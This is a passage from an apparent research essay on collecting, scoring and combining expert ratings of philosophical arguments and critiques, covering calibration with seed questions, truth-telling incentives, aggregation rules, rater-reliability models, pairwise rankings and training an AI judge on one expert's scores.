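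The analyst then scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which measures how plausible the results would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right. With ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. Suppose six fall outside, three on each side, and the other four split evenly around the middle estimates. The score is then about 0.002, because a well-calibrated expert would very rarely do so badly. If all ten fall inside and split evenly, the score is about 0.55. Experts could keep every true value inside by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst multiplies statistical accuracy by a measure of how informative the ranges are and gives more weight to experts with higher products.

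*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports results from 49 studies with 516 experts on subjects including volcanoes, invasive species and airport safety. Only 133 of the experts (26%) passed a conventional 5% test of statistical accuracy, and the best and worst scores in a study generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000. But most studies had at least one expert who passed.

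These differences could have been luck, so Cooke and colleagues compared each real panel with 1,000 scrambled versions, made by shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members. If no expert were consistently better than the others, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at this task.

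They also tested whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. They calculated weights from about 80% of the questions and tested the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. When the method gave all the weight to the best expert, it typically scored twice as high as equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times as high otherwise. But the choice of expert can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which questions the analysts used.

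A project could also give raters of arguments seed questions, such as critiques with a demonstrable mistake, like the one that misreads the first premise about Aunt Dahlia, or decision theory questions with a provable answer. Raters who repeatedly miss such mistakes are probably unsuitable. But these seed questions would not closely resemble the questions of interest, as Cooke's do. A rater could spot every planted mistake and still be unable to tell which objections matter, or could overlook whatever their school of thought overlooks on every question that has no proof.

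Forecasting rationales would make more realistic seed questions, because a project could check whether raters give higher scores to rationales that came with accurate forecasts. But luck affects the outcomes, so each rater would need to score more than 500 rationales even to distinguish two raters whose scores correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and 0.19, like the average ratings in the ACE and Team Dynamics data. Finding good seed questions is also slow. Cooke and colleagues say it requires studying the subject in depth, ideally with a specialist on the team, which partly brings back the original problem.

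### Consistency without correctness

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index needs no answers at all. It starts from the observation that a good rater should give different scores to items of different quality and similar scores to the same item on different occasions:

CWS = variation between items / variation within repeated ratings of the same item

Both quantities are mean squares, the measure of variation used in analysis of variance. Suppose critique A is good, B is middling and C is bad, and three raters score each twice.

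| Rater | A | B | C | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 36 |
| Unsteady | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Steady but backwards | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.8 | 36 |

The steady rater correctly scores higher on the index than the unsteady one. But the third rater gets the same high score despite ranking the critiques in exactly the wrong order, perhaps because C is the longest and this rater rewards length. With two ratings per item, the index contains the same information as the correlation between a rater's first and second scores. An index of 36 corresponds to a self-consistency of 0.95, and one of 3.2 to 0.52. The index can therefore be used to screen out raters who are too erratic to be useful, but a high score doesn't show that a rater is right.

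The CWS index may not distinguish trained people from untrained ones. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. A project that uses the index should change the order of items between sessions, since order affects even philosophers' verdicts.

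### Paying people to be honest

A rater may know what a critique deserves and still report something else, perhaps to fit in with colleagues or to save effort. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring rule that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. Each answer then earns a score:

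score = log(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

People also earn points for accurate predictions. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, so the most popular answer doesn't necessarily win. People score better by answering honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds a critique convincing will expect more people to agree than someone who doesn't, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate how common that view is. This also holds for people who know they are in the minority.

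*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The Bayesian Truth Serum's scoring rule heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores reduced such claims.

An honest answer can still be mistaken, but the same calculation may sometimes help to identify the right one. Suppose 60% of a panel accepts the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument and predicts that 90% will accept it. The other 40% see the mistake but also see why it is tempting, so they predict that 70% will accept it. On average the panel predicts that 18% will reject the critique, when in fact 40% do. Rejection is surprisingly popular, and it is also correct. (Prelec averages the predictions with a geometric mean, which gives a similar result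 here.)

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that organisers can apply the method to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, because they never need to learn the truth. But the method works in this example because the people who see the mistake also understand the people who miss it. Suppose 30% of a panel holds an eccentric view and predicts its own share correctly, while everyone else thinks that only 5% hold it. The average prediction is 12.5%, which is below the actual 30%, so the eccentric view is surprisingly popular, though it could easily be false.

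Simpler schemes, called peer prediction, pay raters according to how well their reports predict someone else's. Raters do well if they are all honest, but they may also do well if they all base their reports on some obvious feature of the text. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is unavoidable when people can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe. Two raters who score critiques by length will agree more closely than two who read carefully and reasonably differ. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people playing a very simple game of this kind soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. They told the truth less often than people who had no incentive to be honest.

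*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adjusts the payments in peer prediction so that honest reporting pays more on average than any other stable pattern of behaviour. This helps when raters already have an honest opinion to report, but it is less clear that it helps with raters who skip the reading. Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. With some probability, the organiser compares a report with a trusted evaluator's and pays for agreement, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. They show that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using the trusted evaluator less. Spot checks suit student coursework, where a teaching assistant can do the checking, but for contested arguments the organiser still has to find an evaluator to trust.

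### Predicting a skilled panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) accepts the need for trusted people but tries to make them accountable to one another. It recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent teams, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report its best guess, their own best strategy is to do the same.

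Karger and colleagues first tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. The first group's prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. The second group's went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The control group's went to people chosen at random.

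On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, matching the panel did slightly worse than direct accuracy rewards (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but still better than no incentive (−0.32). So people rewarded for matching a skilled panel forecast real outcomes about as well as people rewarded for accuracy. But the superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy, so people trying to match them had good reason to think about what would actually happen. A panel rating philosophical arguments would have no such tie to outcomes.

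The second study used questions that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 hypothetical policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved correlated at 0.83 for 2020 and, with fewer policies, at 0.85 for 2021.

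This reliability is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of validity. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave only weak support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues could check the baseline forecasts, which were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but deaths had reached 317,000 by the end of September. Paying forecasters to match one another gives them no reason to correct an error they all expect to share.

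The most serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting opinion. A forecaster who believes the other team is too optimistic scores better by matching its optimism. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though by only about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They also recommend anonymity to prevent collusion, and large teams so that someone on the other side is likely to share any one person's private information.

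*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for judgements such as how insightful an explanation is. This could motivate raters to read carefully. But the argument that it rewards honesty assumes that raters who work hard will expect other hard-working raters to reach the same answer. A rater who values insight but knows that the panel values rigour will score better by imitating the panel. Reciprocal scoring would then hide the disagreement that the project needs to find.

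### One careful expert or a wide panel?

A project also has to decide how many raters to assign to each critique. With 1,500 ratings, it can cover 1,500 critiques with one rater each, 500 with three, or 50 with thirty.

One careful expert can apply a detailed rubric consistently across a large dataset, and repeating some items will measure that consistency. Cooke's results give some support for relying on one expert, since performance weighting helped most when all the weight went to the best one. But the seed questions had identified that expert. Without such a test, a single expert's ratings can't show which verdicts other competent people would reject.

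A few colleagues can catch one another's slips and find passages that people read in different ways, but they are less useful for detecting a shared standard. Suppose a fifth of a field belongs to a minority school. The project needs at least two raters from that school to tell its standard from one rater's eccentricity. Three raters chosen at random from the field will include two or more members of the school only 10% of the time, and none about half the time. With 20 raters, the chance of having at least two rises to 93%. Colleagues are usually worse than a random sample, because people tend to work with others who think as they do.

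A wide panel can reveal schools of thought and show how much a verdict depends on who is asked, though each member may read less carefully. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to many experts and hoping that enough reply. A reasonable compromise is for one or two careful raters to score every critique while a broad, deliberately varied panel scores a random sample. The panel's scores give an estimate of how far other experts would agree with the main raters' verdicts.

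Other researchers can use that estimate only if they know who the raters were. In Romberg's review, 45 of the 103 datasets had no reported information about their raters' backgrounds, and only three had information about political views. Individual ratings were available for 24 datasets. For the rest, nobody can check whether the average conceals a second school of thought.

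## How should conflicting ratings be combined?

Suppose six raters score two arguments. Argument P gets 0.8 from four of them and 0.1 from the other two, while argument Q gets 0.6 from all six. The mean is 0.57 for P and 0.60 for Q, so averaging ranks Q higher. The median is 0.8 for P and 0.6 for Q, so taking the median ranks P higher. P also wins a direct vote, because four of the six raters scored it above Q. Which argument ranks higher therefore depends on the rule used to combine the ratings.

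### Means, medians and majorities

Averaging makes most sense if each score is the truth plus an independent error, because errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel. Averaging also gives strong objections more influence than mild ones. P loses to Q because its two critics rejected it almost completely, and it would have won if they had both given it 0.25. P should lose if the critics found a serious flaw, but not if they misread the argument.

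The median limits the effect of extreme scores. P's median would still be 0.8 if its two critics had given it 0 or 0.5. This protects the result from a careless rater but also removes the influence of a perceptive one, such as the lecturer who gave the Descartes essay 0 after noticing the paraphrased textbook. A pairwise majority discards even more information, since a rater who slightly prefers P counts as much as one who thinks Q is worthless. Majorities of raters can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the same kind of cycle can arise when separate criteria are combined.

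*No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) criticises the median for missing clear differences. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both papers have a median of 8, although no reviewer scored the second lower and one scored it six points higher. The means are 6.75 and 8.25. The median is also less precise than the mean when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A large panel then needs about 57% more raters for its median to be as precise as the original panel's mean.

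But a mean is easier to manipulate. If one of P's supporters reported 1 instead of 0.8, P would tie with Q, and if two did, P would win. P's median would stay the same in both cases. Barceló and colleagues prove that this trade-off is hard to avoid. If a rule changes smoothly with the scores, returns the raters' score when they all agree, and always ranks one paper above another when none of its scores are lower and at least one is higher, then a reviewer will sometimes get a result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. The median therefore suits reviewers who are judging their rivals. The mean is usually better for paid raters with no stake in the result, because they have little reason to exaggerate.

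### Estimating which raters to trust

These rules give every rater equal weight, which wastes information if some raters are much more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers.

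Their method works with categories, so a project would first have to turn its scores into labels such as "sound" and "unsound". It then goes as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each item's label, for instance from the share of raters who chose it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each rater calls a sound argument unsound, and how often they call an unsound one sound. Also estimate what share of all the arguments are sound.
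3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each argument is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which the method's answer differs from the majority's. To apply the example to arguments, suppose 20% of arguments are sound and three raters with the following error rates judge one argument.

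| Rater | Calls sound arguments sound | Calls unsound arguments sound | Verdict on this argument | Effect on the odds that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Sound | × 1.9 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Sound | × 2.2 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Unsound | × 0.125 |

The odds that the argument is sound start at 1 to 4. The first two verdicts roughly quadruple them, and the third divides them by eight. The probability that the argument is sound is then only 0.11, although two of the three raters accepted it. The low starting odds are only part of the reason, since the probability would still be only 0.34 if half of all arguments were sound. The other part is that the third rater rarely rejects a sound argument, while the other two often accept unsound ones.

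The method can use ratings from a biased rater because it estimates separately how often they accept unsound arguments and how often they reject sound ones. Someone who is too generous may still provide strong evidence when they do reject an argument. A rater who calls 90% of arguments sound regardless of quality has no effect on the result, because they are equally likely to give that verdict whether or not the argument is sound.

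Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the senses of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. Word senses suit the method because speakers of a language mostly share them. The method also needs enough items with multiple ratings to compare raters. In LMCA, more than half of the critiques have only one rating, so they could not be used to estimate which raters are accurate.

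### When the majority becomes the answer key

The method assumes that each argument has one true label and that, given this label, raters make errors independently. Raters from different schools violate both assumptions. Suppose seven raters prize rigour and three prize insight. Each rater gives their own school's verdict 90% of the time, and the two schools agree on 60% of the arguments.

The method would almost certainly take the rigour school's verdicts as the true labels, because they explain the agreement among seven raters rather than three. It would estimate that rigour raters are right 90% of the time and insight raters 58%. If all seven rigour raters accepted an argument and all three insight raters rejected it, the estimated odds that it was sound would be nearly two million to one (assuming half of all arguments are sound). A simple count would at least have shown a 7–3 split.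 The odds are so high because the method treats the seven votes as independent evidence, when they mostly show that the rigour school approves.

Passonneau and Carpenter also warn about raters who deliberately answer wrongly. The method can learn to reverse the answers of a few such raters, but if there are too many, it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Honest raters who share a mistake cause the same problem. If seven of the ten had misread Aunt Dahlia's first premise and many similar premises, the method would rate the three careful readers as unreliable.

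### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture, because they know neither the right answers nor which informants are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a model for this, now known as cultural consensus theory. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it infers how much people know from how much they agree, but it also sets conditions the data must meet before anyone relies on the answers.

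In the model, an informant either knows the answer to a question or guesses. Someone who knows 70% of the answers on a test with five options per question will guess a fifth of the rest correctly, and so score 76%. If nobody confers, two informants will agree more often than chance only because both sometimes know the answer. For true-or-false questions, this gives

share of matching answers = ½ + ½ × (first informant's knowledge × second informant's knowledge)

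Suppose Ann and Ben give the same answer to 78% of the questions, Ann and Cara to 70%, and Ben and Cara to 67.5%. The products of each pair's knowledge scores are then 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. The only scores that fit are 0.8 for Ann, 0.7 for Ben and 0.5 for Cara, so the researcher knows how far to trust each of them without seeing any correct answers. Romney and colleagues then work out the answer key by weighting each informant's answers by that person's estimated knowledge. In familiar subjects, they got good results from as few as four informants.

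They cite supporting evidence from a study of the Aguaruna in Peru, in which the anthropologist James Boster led people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, as we would expect if agreement came from knowledge.

The model applies only if the informants share an answer key, answer independently, and are each about as knowledgeable on one question as on another. Romney and colleagues say a truly negative correlation between two informants means they lack common knowledge of the subject or something else has gone wrong. Researchers commonly also run a factor analysis, like the one that found Diederich's five schools, and conclude that there is a single answer key only if the largest factor is several times the size of the next, usually at least three times.

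This test is good at detecting evenly matched schools, but it can miss a small one. It would detect the split between seven rigour raters and three insight raters. All the correlations between raters would be positive, because the schools agree more often than not, but the largest factor would be only about 2.6 times the size of the second. With eight rigour raters and two insight raters, the ratio would be about 4.3 and the panel would pass. The analyst would then use the rigour school's standard as the answer key and record the insight raters as less competent.

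Passing the test is also weaker evidence of a correct answer for arguments than for plant names. A plant's Aguaruna name depends on what the Aguaruna agree to call it, so a consensus among knowledgeable speakers nearly settles the question. Whether an argument works doesn't depend in the same way on what philosophers think of it. Cultural consensus theory, applied to a panel of philosophers, measures how well each one knows the panel's shared standard, even if that standard is mistaken.

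### Comparing arguments in pairs

Projects can also ask raters which of two arguments is better, which removes any disagreement that comes only from some raters being more generous than others. To turn these choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a positive number called its merit:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = merit of A / (merit of A + merit of B)

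If A has a merit of 3 and B has a merit of 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer A 75% of the time. If C has a merit of 9, they should prefer it to A 75% of the time and to B 90% of the time. A computer finds the merits that make the observed choices most likely. Raters don't have to compare every pair, because the model can predict how C would do against B from how each did against A.

*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) tested how many comparisons could be skipped when ranking arguments. It used 20 debate topics with 32 arguments each, for which other researchers had collected five judgements on every possible pair, or 2,480 judgements per topic. Rankings based on about 370 of these judgements correlated at 0.92 with the full ranking, and rankings based on 176 correlated at 0.82. The paper recommends spending a fixed budget on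 more pairs instead of repeated judgements of the same pair. That is efficient if all the raters are trying to measure the same quality, but a project studying disagreement needs several people to judge the same pair.

Gienapp and colleagues followed their own advice when they built a set of 1,271 debate arguments, using one crowdworker per comparison. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models repeat the 13,952 published comparisons for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The models could pick either argument or call a tie. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworker 53% of the time, while always choosing the first argument would have agreed about 47% of the time. But each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, so a small advantage per comparison produced a much better ranking. The ranking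 from Llama-70B's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.12 for always choosing the first argument.

It's hard to say whether 0.48 is good, because with only one human judgement per pair, nobody can estimate how noisy the human ranking is or what a perfect judge would score. Llama-70B's ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen2.5-72B's, a model from a different developer, but each correlated at only about 0.47 with the human ranking. The two models may share habits that the crowdworkers lack, or both may track quality fairly well while the human ranking is noisy. All 12 models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

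A second 2026 project, *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues), had several people judge each pair, though it ranked arguments by political position instead of quality. It used 100 arguments from the British television debate programme *Question Time*. For each of 934 pairs, three people chose the more left-wing argument and three others chose the more right-wing one. All three people gave the same answer for only 28% of the pairs in the first task and 23% in the second. But when a Bradley–Terry model combined each task's choices into a ranking, the two rankings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89.

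The same paper treats this as evidence that people are better at comparing arguments than at judging them one at a time, because alpha was only 0.31 when they judged whether single arguments were political at all. That comparison is unfair because the 0.31 describes individual answers, while the 0.89 describes rankings that each combine thousands of answers, and the questions were also different. For AI models, which scored each argument separately, agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The 0.86 in the paper's summary applies only to pairs on which both the people and the models were confident.

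### What a ranking leaves out

Bradley–Terry merits have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so a merit of 5 doesn't show whether an argument is good. If all ten critiques in a set are terrible, one will still get the highest merit, and a developer who rewards an AI model for writing it will be rewarding a terrible critique. Merits from separate topics aren't comparable either, unless raters have compared some arguments across topics.

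Gienapp and colleagues fix the scale by adding an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against every real one. This makes the calculation more stable, but the imaginary argument's position depends on the other arguments in the set, so it doesn't represent any particular level of quality. A better anchor would be a few real critiques whose absolute scores raters already agree on, such as the good and bad critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument. Each new critique would then rank above or below critiques of known quality.

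A ranking also loses the strength of each preference. If the six raters compare only P and Q, P wins four votes to two and gets twice Q's merit. P would get the same merit if the two raters who prefer Q had given P 0.59 instead of 0.1. The ratio measures how often raters prefer P, not how much better P is. If a panel splits evenly between two schools that each strongly prefer a different argument, the two arguments get equal merit, as if every rater had found them equally good.

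### Learning a panel's weights

When raters weigh criteria differently, an argument's overall score depends on who rates it. Organisers can try to prevent this by prescribing the weights. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. They wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers, but the rule would also have favoured a clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect. Many reviewers ignored it.

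Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, learn the weighting of criteria from the reviews themselves. Each review contains scores for several criteria and an overall score. Their method fits a single function that predicts the overall scores from the criteria scores as closely as possible, with the constraint that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the result. The organisers then replace each reviewer's overall score with the function's output.

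The earlier critique scored 0.9 for strength and 0.4 for clarity. A rater who favoured strength gave it 0.75 overall, and one who favoured clarity gave it 0.55. If three of five raters favour strength, the learned function returns the median, 0.75. A critique with these criteria scores then gets 0.75 even if only the two raters who favour clarity read it.

The function depends on how the method measures errors. Noothigattu and colleagues looked for a measure that meets three conditions: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the function returns that score; a paper with better scores never ends up below one with worse scores; and no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinion by lying. Within a large family of measures, only the sum of absolute errors meets all three. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail. One breaks the second condition by giving a paper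 with scores of 2, 0 and 0 a combined score of 0.25, and a paper with scores of 1, 0 and 0 a combined score of 0.30.

The paper applies the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The function's overall scores differed from the reviewers' own by an average of 0.47 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If the conference had used the new scores to accept the same number of papers, 79.2% of its choices would have been the same. Different weights probably don't explain all the changes, because the real committee could also consider discussions and the text of the reviews. The paper suggests that the new selection is arguably better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but it had no independent measure of quality to test this.

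Barceló and colleagues object that the method's good properties depend on the unrealistic assumption that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores. Without this assumption, the original conditions no longer hold, and a reviewer can sometimes change the result greatly with a tiny misreport. This is a serious problem in practice, because reviewers disagree substantially about each criterion as well as about the weights. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to identify reviews whose overall scores reflected an unusual weighting. A person can then look at the review before anyone changes its score.

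Even if the method works perfectly, it applies the majority's weighting to every paper. If the majority prizes tidiness, an insightful but untidy paper can no longer succeed by reaching reviewers who value insight more. Conference organisers could learn separate functions for different groups, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but Noothigattu and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently. Someone would also have to decide which group's function applies to which paper.

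### Should raters talk to each other?

Discussion can correct an oversight that most raters share, because one rater can point out what the others missed. If P's two critics gave it 0.1 because they noticed that its conclusion doesn't follow, the other four may agree as soon as they hear this. Combining scores by a formula such as averaging can't correct the oversight, because it leaves out the reasons behind the scores.

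Raters can score independently, meet to discuss their largest differences, and then score again, as in the LMCA test, where most large gaps closed. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, raters never meet. A coordinator collects their scores and reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks for new scores, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or stubborn rater to dominate. But if the summary includes the group's average, raters can still move towards it without reconsidering the argument. The coordinator can reduce this pressure by sending the reasons before the scores, or by leaving the scores out.

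Agreement rises whether raters correct a mistake or just conform. Suppose four raters overlook a fallacy and give an argument 0.7, while a fifth notices it and gives 0.1. All five may end up at 0.1 if the fifth rater explains the fallacy well, or at 0.7 if the fifth gives in. The spread disappears either way, so we can't tell from the final agreement which happened.

The way scores change during discussion can suggest whether raters corrected mistakes or conformed. Raters who correct a mistake should be able to say what they had missed, and the group should sometimes move towards a minority. If scores nearly always move towards the initial majority, conformity is a more likely explanation, although majorities are also often right. The strongest check is whether a second panel, discussing the same arguments separately, reaches similar scores. The NIH panels failed this check, and committee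 discussion at NeurIPS barely made scores more reproducible. It also helps to have some raters score again without discussion, to show how much of any improvement comes from rereading alone.

Discussion can also make raters' errors correlate, so that averaging removes less noise. If the errors of six raters correlate at 0.5 after they have talked, averaging their scores removes only as much noise as averaging 1.7 independent raters would. Dawid and Skene's method and cultural consensus theory also require independent answers, so both would treat the raters' agreement as stronger evidence than it is. It therefore makes sense to collect and keep independent scores first, then discuss only the arguments whose scores differ widely, which would include P but not Q. If P's critics still give it 0.1 after everyone has understood their objection, the remaining disagreement is less likely to be due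 to a slip.

### Publishing every rating

Perspectivism is the view that a dataset should preserve its raters' differing judgements instead of reducing them to one label. Its supporters point out that any single score discards information that others may need. An argument that all six raters scored 0.57 has the same mean as P, but the raters agree that it is mediocre, whereas they are split over whether P is very good or very bad. A researcher who has only the means can't tell the two arguments apart or work out what scores another rule for combining the ratings would have given.

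The full distribution of scores would show the difference. Individual ratings with an anonymous label for each rater would also show whether P's two critics agree on other arguments, which can't be learned from separate distributions for each argument. Publishing the ratings takes little work once a project has collected them, though people may be able to guess who gave which score if the panel is small.

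But a journal still has to accept or reject a paper, and most methods of training an AI model need a number to indicate which of its answers was better. Developers can train a model to predict the whole distribution, but using its predictions to choose between P and Q still requires a decision rule. Saying that both groups of raters have a legitimate point of view doesn't settle which argument to reward.

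Jury learning, which Gordon and several of the same colleagues developed after *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, makes this choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a new text. The user then specifies who should sit on an imaginary jury, for example by setting each group's share of the seats, and the system combines the predicted scores of jurors who fit that description. Someone who thinks a dataset's raters were unrepresentative can change the jury without collecting new ratings, as long as the dataset has enough ratings from the people they want to include.

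The jury's membership can matter more than the formula. If the four raters who liked P and the two who rejected it belong to different schools, a jury with six members from each school would give P a mean and a median of 0.45, and Q would win under both rules. Choosing the jury therefore means deciding how much influence each school deserves, which can't be determined from the ratings. The method also depends on accurately predicting individual raters' scores, which is difficult for raters who have scored only a few arguments.

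A project that has to publish one score can still calculate the results under several reasonable rules and mark the arguments whose ranking changes. When every rater scores one argument higher than another, the mean, the median and a majority vote all give the same ranking. When the rules give different rankings, as they do for P and Q, users should know that the published ranking depends on a choice the project made after the raters had finished.

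## What does a model learn from contested ratings?

A judge trained on human ratings learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement. How much harm the mistakes do depends on whether they are random or consistent.

Suppose 50 critiques in a training set share a weakness, such as attacking only a minor premise, and each deserves 0.4. A rater scores each one once, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. Nothing in the texts predicts these errors, so a model can apply only the average score to new critiques of this kind. The error in that average has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √50, or about 0.03. On a new critique with the same weakness, the model will usually come much closer to 0.4 than the rater would. Real critiques don't fall into such neat groups, but a model can average scores over any feature that many texts share.

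Now suppose the rater also adds 0.1 to long critiques, and all 50 are long. The model learns to give them about 0.5, so its typical error is √(0.03² + 0.1²), or about 0.10. Training on 5,000 of these critiques would shrink the random part to 0.003 but leave the total at 0.10. The model's typical error is still smaller than the rater's, which is 0.22, but the model has learned to treat length as part of quality. This bias is realistic, since forecasters in both the ACE and Team Dynamics data gave longer rationales higher ratings. Adding other people's ratings will dilute the bias if only some raters have it, but won't help if they all do.

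### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a related effect, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong AI model on labels from a weaker model, which stood in for human raters. The strong model often outperformed the weaker one, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) recounts. This is likely because the strong model already had the relevant abilities and mainly learned from the labels which ones to use.

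Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers, which is 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the team applied another of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model improved by only half a point, which could be chance.

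The agents found their methods by submitting predictions to a server that held the correct labels and reported a score. Nobody can build such a server for philosophical arguments. Consistent errors are another obstacle. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical model, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer. Mixing in other data that is also biased generally doesn't fix this.

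### Training a judge on one expert's scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests how much a model can learn from LMCA, where Emery Cooper has rated nearly every critique. The usual way to get a rating from a model is to let it reason at length several times and average the results. This takes a lot of compute, and training a model to reason well would require good written reasoning about each critique, whereas LMCA consists mostly of scores without explanations.

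The experimenters instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning first. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit before it writes one, so the experimenters used the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, as the rating. If the model gives 3 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%, the rating is 3.4. Skipping the reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108.

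They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained it for three epochs, or passes through the critiques, and repeated this with five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

The target for each critique was a spread of probabilities centred on the expert's score. With a standard deviation of one digit, for example, a score of 4 becomes a target of 40% for 4, 24% each for 3 and 5, and 5% each for 2 and 6. If the target were only 4, a model nearly certain of 3 could receive the same loss as one nearly certain of 8. With the spread, a miss of four digits adds about 16 times as much loss as a miss of one, provided the model's own probabilities are equally spread out. The spread suits scores that could easily have been slightly different on another day. It may also reduce overconfidence, which *Calibrated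 Decision Rewards* (2026) describes as a serious problem in judges whose scores come from the probabilities they assign to each digit.

Training the model to match only the average would have left a loophole, because the model could match an average of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

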